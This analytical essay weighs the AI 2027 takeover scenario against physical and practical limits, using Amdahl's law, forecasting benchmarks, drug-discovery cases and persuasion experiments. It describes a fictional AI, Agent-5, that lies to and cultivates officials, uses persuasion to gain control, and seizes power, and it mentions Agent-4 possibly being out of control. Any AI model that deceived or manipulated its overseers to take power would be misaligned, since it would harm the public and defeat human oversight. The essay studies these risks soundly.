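Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, accuses writers on AI safety of treating the physical world as a chessboard, as if a superintelligence could predict the unpredictable, copy global supply chains overnight, and attack everywhere at once without anyone noticing the preparations. AI 2027 is Kaveh's main example. The charge is only partly fair to AI 2027, whose machines spend about two years openly building factories before they attack.

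Chess has unusual features that help the stronger player. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and every piece goes exactly where its owner puts it. A program can also practise millions of games very cheaply. In war, generals sometimes disobey, enemies hide their forces, and nobody can replay events to see how other choices would have turned out, so the cleverer side is less certain to win.

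Even in Go, superhuman play has not guaranteed victory. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. This fits Barak and Edelman's picture of humans using AI tools against a stronger AI, although a general superintelligence might notice such a trick and adapt.

The usual reply to all these arguments is that a player only has to be better than its opponent, however far both are from perfect play. AI Impacts lists competitive tasks among those where more skill keeps helping, because the opponent keeps trying to win back what it has lost.

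Luck can still make a real advantage small, and then it matters how often the two sides compete. For example, an AI might win 55% of its contests against humans, with each result independent of the others.

| Number of contests | Chance that the AI wins most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Casinos make money in this way from even smaller advantages. So even if the ceiling is close to the human level, an AI could still be nearly certain to profit in the long run from share trading or advertising. But a coup is a single contest, and an AI that failed might not get another chance. Agent-5 has thousands of conversations with officials, which is closer to the bottom row of the table, but they are not independent. If one official caught it lying, it could lose the trust of all of them at once.

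### Telling a low ceiling from a high one

Mathematicians can analyse noughts and crosses completely, so nobody disputes its ceiling. For most other tasks, people have to infer the ceiling from performance, which is much less reliable.

| Task | Ceiling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Low | Careful play always leads to a draw |
| Weather a month ahead | Low | Errors grow exponentially, and forecasts fail after about 10 days |
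| Go | Far above the best humans | Programs overtook the best professionals by a wide margin |
| Mathematics | Far above the best humans | AI has solved problems that defeated experts for decades |
| Political forecasting | Unknown, perhaps not far above the best humans | AI has roughly caught up with superforecasters but has not clearly passed them |
| Strategy and politics | Unknown | Each situation happens only once |

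When the best human performance at a skill stops improving, people may have reached the ceiling, or they may all be making the same mistakes. In Go, it became clear that people had not reached the ceiling only when programs surpassed them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. It argues that once people automate a mental task, computers generally end up far better at it than humans.

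Board games and protein structure prediction have clear right answers, but politics does not. Nobody can rerun an election with a better campaign, so nobody can measure how far the best strategists fall short of the best possible strategy. A superintelligence might find a great deal of room for improvement, or hardly any.

An AI could also stall near the human level without reaching a ceiling. Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that the limits of training data make it easier to improve up to the human level than beyond it. He adds that AIs tend to be superhuman at some parts of a task and foolish at others, while genius requires many skills with no serious gaps.

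### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting is the most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main benchmark, ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it draws its questions from prediction markets and public databases. The models forecast events that have not happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training.

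ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. That is roughly the difference between being right 89% and 91% of the time, for a forecaster who is equally confident about every question and whose confidence matches their accuracy. Earlier that year, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that on 464 Metaculus questions the leading models seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters.

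The gap between AI and the best human forecasters then closed quickly. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match them, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. Early in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 points, about a year of progress, and projected that AI would close it in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July the institute reported that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

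Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the institute compares each new AI with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The AIs and humans answered different questions, and the statistical method that adjusts for this becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable. Metaculus results also suggest caution. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that by May, AI was approaching the accuracy of the site's crowd but was still far behind its professional forecasters.

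The evidence doesn't yet settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and on this evidence it hasn't. But AI has caught up, or nearly caught up, much faster than Silver expected. The models' scores should now level off if the ceiling is close to the human level, and keep improving if the AI 2027 group is right.

One result is evidence for a nearby ceiling on prediction. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench questions where forecasters were given the current prediction-market price, which serves as the market's forecast. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, though two entries came close, one of them the superforecasters' median. But the price is hard to beat because it combines many people's knowledge,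 and none of the AIs tested was a superintelligence.

A ceiling on forecasting accuracy would not limit the number of forecasts. Superforecasters are rare and need time for each question, but an AI that was only as accurate could forecast the likely reactions of every legislator and general, every hour, for very little money.

### Mathematics and work that is hard to check

Mathematics has moved much faster. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. According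 to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a computer had checked the proof, and researchers found simpler versions within days. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

Of the two October results, the Unique Games proof confirms a ceiling. It implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt. The refutation removes a ceiling that many experts had believed in. People who argue from ceilings should therefore distinguish proven limits from assumed ones.

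Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A computer can test every step of a formal proof, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and throw away the failures. Developers can also use the results to train the next model. This fits Barak and Edelman's argument that AI will do best where others can judge the finished work on its own.

AI does less well where checking takes expert judgement. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Staff graded the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.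 They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, so they could not yet replace the human judges.

The test comes from one organisation, and its tasks may suit people who already know how Epoch works. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. METR also found in November that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, as well as on those with checkable answers. Progress has still been much faster on easily checked work.

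Barak and Edelman explain why long plans are harder to learn. If each step of a plan has a 90% chance of avoiding a dead end, a 50-step plan succeeds 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about once in 200 attempts, so an AI learning by trial and error rarely finds out what works. In chess, the AI can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but a government can't return to an earlier year to try a different policy.

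The AI Futures Project answers that future AIs will learn much more from each example, as humans already do. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took decades. The group treats social skill like any other skill, and asks how efficiently ChatGPT would have to learn to discover something useful from hundreds of millions of conversations a day. The argument is strong for skills such as conversation and salesmanship, where feedback is immediate. An AI can learn from a conversation whether an official liked its advice, but it can take years to find out whether the advice was good.

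## How fast thinking becomes working technology

Even where skill can still improve a great deal, no one knows whether a clever design works until someone builds and tests it. Experiments take time and materials, and often need a regulator's permission. Many sceptics therefore expect a superintelligence to spend most of its time waiting on experiments.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how long it can take to get from a design to a usable product. In January 2020 Moderna and government scientists settled on a design two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. But the design drew on years of research into related viruses, which cleverer scientists might have finished sooner. Governments also shortened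 the process by paying for production in advance and letting stages of testing overlap. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

### The arithmetic of a slow step

Engineers who design computers have a formula for this problem, known as Amdahl's law after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and thinking becomes *s* times faster. The thinking now takes *p*/*s* of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project therefore goes faster by

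speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking takes 80% of a project's time and becomes 50 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6. In a ten-month project, eight months of thinking shrink to about five days, but the two months of experiments remain. Even infinitely fast thinking would speed the project up only fivefold.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 50 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 200 times faster | Upper limit |
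|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 95% | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 34 | 67 | 100 |
| 100% | 50 | 200 | none |

The last row describes pure mathematics, which needs no experiments. This helps explain why AI has progressed so fast there. In most of the table, the share of time taken by slow steps matters much more than the speed of thought. To do a century's engineering in a year, an AI would have to cut the slow steps to less than 1% of the time whole projects take now. If those steps take up 20% today, they would have to become more than 20 times faster.

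### A century in six months

In AI 2027, a century passes within the Agent-5 collective in the six months to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume in a note that Agent-5 thinks about 200 times faster than a human, so half a year amounts to 100 years. They mean a century of reading, writing and argument, in which the AIs' institutions rise and fall and their theories change. If experiments take up a quarter or a fifth of ordinary research time, the formula gives only two or two and a half years of technological progress in those six months.

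The scenario partly allows for this. Agent-5 has only a few months' experience of most professions, so some people briefly remain better at niche skills. New medicines arrive every week, but FDA approval in the story is still "excruciatingly slow".

Agent-4's earlier 50-fold multiplier, by contrast, measures progress in algorithms. Experiments on algorithms run on chips in the company's own data centre, so nobody has to grow cells, pour concrete or ask permission, and engineers can stop a failing experiment within minutes. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research paper behind this part of the scenario, also argues that developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train a better AI, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. We therefore can't infer from the multiplier how fast Agent-4 could develop a drug or a missile.

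Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that limited computing power severely slows even research on algorithms. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at about 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose research needs more computing. They reasoned that a researcher working 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own time, and so would get about 22% of the benefit, a speedup of about 7 (30 × 0.22). They then adjusted for the larger number of AI copies, their greater skill and their lack of variety, and arrived at a speedup of about 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. Another of their methods gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Both figures are careful guesses, and the gap between them shows how uncertain they are.

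In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman argues that such multipliers are still far too high. Research can speed up hundreds or thousands of times only if almost every activity in it speeds up, and AI research includes many activities besides coding, such as collecting data and judging the quality of vague or subjective answers. Newman says Amdahl's law often starts to limit the gains when engineers try to make a system only twice as fast.

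Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagine an AI that can't run experiments faster but is much better at choosing them. Even if running experiments took up half of researchers' time, progress could more than double, because they would learn more from each one. Newman replies that this argument would hold if progress were the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, but that research has too many separate parts to work this way.

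The discussion that followed, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives an example in which AI provides little help with ten out of 200 activities. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster. But the superhuman AI researcher in AI 2027 does every mental task 30 times faster than a person, including those at which it is no more skilful. The remaining 1% is therefore also done 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted that he had misunderstood what the scenario meant by a superhuman AI researcher, though he still found the highest speed-ups hard to believe. One of AI 2027's authors conceded that people who plan long projects tend to underestimate them, and that the forecast might share this bias.

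The reply works for mental tasks only. An AI that thinks 30 times faster doesn't make bacteria divide 30 times faster.

### Making the slow steps shorter

In AI 2027, superintelligent AIs still need experiments and a great deal of practical experience, which they get because the government lets them direct factories, laboratories and military suppliers. In Dwarkesh Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview from April 2025, Kokotajlo contrasted this with older stories in which an AI emails a laboratory and immediately starts building nanotechnology. Kokotajlo and Alexander think the AIs would learn much faster than people do, because the share of the work that is slow isn't fixed.

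An AI could spend less time on experiments by running fewer and choosing them better. In the example above, an AI that needed only a quarter of the experiments would cut the slow share from 20% to 5% of the original project time, and the whole project would go 15 times faster instead of 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two hypothetical companies. The researchers guessed that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher would progress about six times faster than one staffed by median researchers, and that choosing experiments better would account for about a threefold gain. The sample was small and consisted of the forecasters' acquaintances, and their guesses concern AI research, where a bad experiment wastes only computer time.

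An AI could also run many experiments at once. Suppose a recipe has six steps, with two options at each, and only the finished product shows whether a combination works. Testing all 64 combinations at the same time takes one round. With 20 steps there are over a million combinations, so even a rich laboratory has to rule most of them out first. If researchers can test each step separately, they need only two trials per step, but they have to wait for each result before starting the next step. Extra laboratories can save time, but the cost rises steeply with the number of steps, so good judgement about which options to ignore becomes very valuable.

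Simulation can replace some experiments. Alexander suggested in the interview that if engineers now do half their work by simulation and half by testing, a superintelligence might do 90% by simulation. If testing takes half of a project's time, faster thinking can at most double the project's speed, but if testing takes a tenth, it can speed the project up at most tenfold. However, a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge it is built on. Aircraft designers can rely on well-tested equations for airflow, but biologists have nothing comparable for a whole human body.

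Organisations can also rearrange their work around the slow steps. An AI company usually divides its chips among several teams, because each team spends much of its time writing code, and its chips would stand idle if no other team used them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that giving the best team all the chips, instead of a fifth of them, would make it only about 1.5 times faster today, but about five times faster if AI wrote the code almost instantly.

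Regulation is the delay that governments can most easily remove. In the interview, Alexander raised the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that an AI's brilliant theories might stay in the data centre because laws and institutions would slow their use. Alexander accepted that this could happen if there were no arms race. But if American and Chinese leaders both feared falling behind, he expected them to waive the rules, as they do in the scenario's special economic zones. This is a plausible account of how governments behave under threat, but waiving rules would not shorten the delays that come from chemistry and biology.

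### One year or ten

Kokotajlo told Patel that superintelligence in the story takes about a year to turn its ideas into practical technology, but that it could take several. He expected it to be fast because there would be about a million copies, comparable to the number of scientists who do most of the important work today, they would think 50 or 100 times faster, and they would learn more from each experiment than the best human could.

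Patel doubted that inventions come mainly from a small group of brilliant researchers. Engineers built steam engines before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and the Wright brothers learned to fly largely by trial and error. Many inventions have also depended on progress in unrelated industries. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, took off only after the video game industry paid for powerful graphics chips. Patel imagined asking a million superintelligences in the 1960s to cure cancer. If the cure required a detailed computer simulation of a cell, they would first have to invent 40 years' worth of chip factories.

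Alexander replied that there is probably more than one way to cure cancer, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. He also thought that lucky accidents mostly happen to skilled people already working on something related. Kokotajlo added that if progress came from trying things at random, the biggest companies would win. He said small AI firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic had instead overtaken much larger rivals because they had a clearer idea of where they were going.

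That is good evidence that judgement matters, but it again comes from software. When Alexander turned to physical engineering, his best example was Elon Musk's SpaceX, which progressed much faster than NASA. He imagined a separate copy of the AI working full-time to improve each of a rocket's 10,000 parts, which Musk could not do. Patel pointed out that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments, many of which failed in unexpected ways, even though engineers had been building rockets since the Second World War.

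They disagreed less than it first seemed. Both expected the AIs to learn by doing across the whole economy, and Kokotajlo summed up their difference as one year against ten until a robot economy could run without people. He was much less confident about what would come afterwards, and said it would not matter to the story if nanotechnology took 100 years. Alexander put the chance of events moving as fast as the scenario at only about 20%, and defended it as a possibility that people should prepare for.

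A ten-year delay would still matter a great deal because it would give governments time to notice what the AI was doing and rival developers time to catch up. But it would not by itself restore control that officials had already handed over.

### Cultural evolution and individual genius

Patel also drew on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who, like Grace, credits human success more to knowledge built up over generations than to individual cleverness. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death in the Australian interior, where the local Aboriginal people lived on plants and fish. They ate the same seeds as the local people but didn't know how to prepare them safely. Patel joked that Henrich's argument had made him wonder whether superintelligence was "fake", since a clever newcomer may be almost helpless if knowledge accumulates mostly over generations.

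Alexander thought the comparison was unfair because Aboriginal people had a head start of about 50,000 years. A team of modern botanists could work out which Australian plants are safe to eat in far less time. Similarly, a superintelligence would begin with what humans have written down and then learn faster than we did, with hundreds of thousands of copies sharing their discoveries.

His reply explains how an AI could catch up with human knowledge, but a superintelligence would have to go beyond it to invent new weapons. Much useful knowledge is also missing from books. Patel mentioned workers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, who find small improvements on the factory floor. An AI might collect this knowledge far more efficiently than any company does now by asking the workers, watching them through cameras and recording every result. It would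 still need access to the factories and the workers' cooperation.

Patel and Kokotajlo debated the question by imagining modern people sent to the Roman Empire. The industrial revolution was still many centuries away, and Kokotajlo wondered whether visitors who knew roughly what to build could bring it about in 200 years, or in 20. Patel would rather send people who knew the history than a superintelligence that didn't. Kokotajlo preferred the superintelligence, because it could figure out the main ideas for itself and would need less practice to make them work. The answer depends on how much technology an AI can deduce without trying things out.

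### Amodei's middle position

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, argues that physical and practical limits would prevent a superior intelligence from transforming the world in days. He finds it equally implausible that such an intelligence would add very little.

Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. He asks similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task, and how soon. Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them, so more intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and researchers often need the result of one experiment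 before they can design the next. Laws and people's habits also slow progress.

Amodei expects AI to find ways round these limits over time, though not round the laws of physics. An AI might at first have to wait for experiments on animals, then invent a way of learning the same things from cells in a dish. It might build missing instruments or help improve the clinical trial system.

Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, especially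 as most of the discoveries do not depend on one another. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

Amodei's CRISPR example is persuasive because it shows a discovery that was waiting for an idea more than for data. But discoveries look easier afterwards, and we more readily remember the neglected ideas that worked than the many that failed. His tenfold speed-up is also an expert's judgement, not a measurement. By Amdahl's law, it requires the slow steps to take less than a tenth of the time that all the research takes now.

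Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a century of progress in a decade too cautious a forecast. They differ from Amodei partly because the two sides have different AI in mind. Amodei describes millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. AI 2027 uses his phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", for the AI of June 2027, six months before superintelligence arrives in its scenario. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, keeps the same definition of powerful AI and discusses the dangers from that starting point.

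### Drugs, materials and robot laboratories

Laboratory evidence so far fits Amodei's picture of uneven gains. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for safety studies took about 18 months, when it often takes three years or more. Testing took much longer. In June 2025, more than four years after announcing the molecule, Insilico and its partners published results from a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients taking the highest dose and fell by 20 in those taking a placebo. The result is encouraging, but only larger and longer trials can show whether the drug works.

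Drugs often fail in those trials. In May 2025 the American company Recursion, which also relies heavily on AI, dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer-term results did not confirm early signs of benefit. AI had helped find the drug, but the company still had to wait for patients' results to learn that it was not good enough.

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the task in which AI has come closest to replacing experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted over 200 million shapes, after learning from about 170,000 that laboratories had worked out over roughly 50 years. It is a strong example of simulation replacing laboratory work, but such a simulation can need a lot of laboratory data first.

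Claims about new materials have held up less well. In 2023 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that a robot laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, but outside chemists concluded that none was new. The robots had sped up mixing and heating, but the software that identified the products made mistakes. In 2024 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that scientists using AI had discovered 44% more materials. Many people quoted the figure until the university announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

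A clearer success came in February 2026, when OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 chose mixtures of chemicals for making a protein, robots tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. The laboratory could test thousands of mixtures at once, but GPT-5 had to wait for the results of each of the six rounds. The task also suited automation unusually well, since the reactions need no living cells, finish within hours and produce a number that a machine can read. A treatment for lung disease or a new missile takes far longer to test.

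## Persuading ordinary people: the experiments

A missile can take years to test, but a chatbot can test an argument in a few minutes. Persuasion also needs no factory, so a superintelligence could use it from the first day. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that AIs could win people over before they had automated anything, then use that support to get their factories built.

Since 2024, more than 100,000 people have taken part in large controlled experiments in which AI tried to change their opinions or behaviour. The results are unusually clear, but people often cite them to support claims the experiments did not test.

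### Four claims about persuasion

Someone who says that AI will be dangerously persuasive may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What the AI would do | Role in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Mind control by text | Type something that makes a typical person betray their deepest commitments | Left out |
| Superpersuasion | Change minds clearly better than the most persuasive humans | Agent-5 can do it, but the plot does not need it |
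| Ordinary influence at scale | Argue about as well as a good campaigner, with millions of people at once | Possible once OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028 |
| Emotional dependence | Become a companion whom people can't bear to lose | Officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day |

In a box in AI 2027 headed "Superpersuasion", Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately do not claim that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything. They imagine a reader scoffing at the idea that text on a screen could hack someone's brain and turn them into a traitor, and reply "Well, maybe!" But they are unsure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so it does not happen in the story.

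Agent-5 uses only ordinary lobbying methods, but it gives better advice and reacts faster than any human lobbyist could. Kokotajlo and colleagues think they have, if anything, understated what superhuman persuasion could do.

The general public in AI 2027 is hard to win over. In October 2027 a newspaper reports that Agent-4 may be out of control, and in the backlash a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In November most of the public supports negotiating with China over a pause, but the president decides to carry on. People come round in 2028, when the economy is booming, and even suspicious people often become less so after long conversations with Agent-5. Mass persuasion in the scenario helps keep people content after the AI is in charge, but it isn't how the AI gets there.

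### Bill Clinton and the bell curve

Alexander thinks a superintelligence could probably persuade better than any human, though he calls this a weak prediction. He sees charisma as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others, with Bill Clinton at the far end of the bell curve, like Usain Bolt in running. If physics prevented anyone from running faster than 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched at that speed and nobody would stand out. Bolt does stand out, so Alexander thinks his record reflects how many humans there are and not a natural limit, and that the same is true of Clinton.

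The arithmetic of bell curves supports part of this. About one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average, one in 3.5 million at least five, and one in a billion at least six. The best of eight billion people should therefore be a little over six standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand times as many people a little over seven. This calculation doesn't account for what a nonhuman mind could do.

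The weak point is the step from talent to results. Nobody has measured charisma on a natural scale, so we don't know that it follows a bell curve. Even if it does, and the curve has no visible limit, a persuader's results can still have one, because they also depend on the listener. Suppose 90% of voters have firmly made up their minds. The best campaigner in history could then win over only the other 10%, and a campaigner twice as gifted could do no better.

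Alexander's reasoning does offer a useful test, though. If there is a limit, skilled people should bunch together just below it.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, which tested how much skilled persuaders differ in ability and whether AI could beat them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, funded the work. The persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

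The first three experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. Hackenburg and colleagues report how many percentage points average agreement moved compared with the group that had the unrelated chat.

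The AI persuaders were six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, with instructions to rely on facts and evidence. Their human rivals were much better prepared than those in earlier studies:

- 132 ordinary Prolific workers, chosen to represent the British population.
- 87 of the best performers from a three-week tournament, in which 1,154 people had tried to persuade strangers over four rounds.
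- 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The best performers in the last three groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

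| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more factual claims per conversation, but it improved their results by only about one point, which could have been chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. (The 4.6 in the table compares the uncoached debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.) Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

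Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, because averages can hide a few exceptional individuals. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters counted twice. The highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI's average. The method pulls extreme individual results towards the group's average, which makes an exceptional persuader harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 appeared significantly more persuasive than the AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

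The AI therefore outperformed every group it faced, including people who had years of practice and money at stake. The experiments did not include politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, and they tested only written persuasion. A person's presence and reputation might count for more face to face, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video added little to the persuasiveness of political messages.

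### An advantage in speed and volume

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a handicapped AI, which had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. The restrictions cut the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero.

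The researchers think the full-speed AI was more persuasive because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation. It made about 37, and the handicapped version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Participants also rated the handicapped AI lower. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it fell most. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell about half as far.

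This result changes how the bell-curve argument should be read. Skilled humans did bunch together, with an average shift of between 7 and 10 points for each skilled group. The statistical model found no difference between individual elite debaters, though with fewer than 20 conversations each, it could easily have missed small ones. By Alexander's reasoning, the bunching suggests a limit, and the AI restricted to short, slow messages ran into it too. But the limit was on how much anyone can say in such messages, and the full-speed AI easily exceeded it.

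So Alexander was right that the best human persuader can be surpassed, at least in text, but the AI in these experiments won by being quick and well informed, not by having more of Clinton's charm. Its advantage might also be smaller outside the experiment, because the software stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of ready-made arguments would have been faster, and one with an AI assistant could have been as fast as the AI.

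Reading time may also limit how many claims an AI can make. The full-speed AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (294 words a message over about six and a half exchanges). An adult reading at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute would need eight minutes to read them, more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. If the AI tripled its output, the listener would not have time to read it all. To be much more persuasive in the same time, a superintelligence would need better arguments or a better choice of arguments for each listener.

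Today's models may have a lot of room to improve at choosing what to tell a particular person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader had to steer someone towards one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. Against a simple program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and wanted. When it had to find this out by asking questions, it did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. With real people as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, though the difference was clear only when it could see what the targets knew and wanted. It persuaded them through rhetoric, without working out what was in their minds. If a superintelligence could do that as well, current results would understate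 what it could achieve, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

### Bigger models and better training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already identified the number of claims a model makes as a cause of persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers tested which changes to a model make it more persuasive, and their results are the best available evidence on how fast this skill might grow.

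Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored about 11.8 points. If the trend continued, doubling that score through size alone would take about 25 million times as much computing power, which nobody will build soon.

Later training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, though the two were probably about the same size. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This improved freely downloadable models by 2.3 points on average and made one small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. It helped the leading commercial models much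 less.

Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well. Tailoring arguments to the listener's personal information, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

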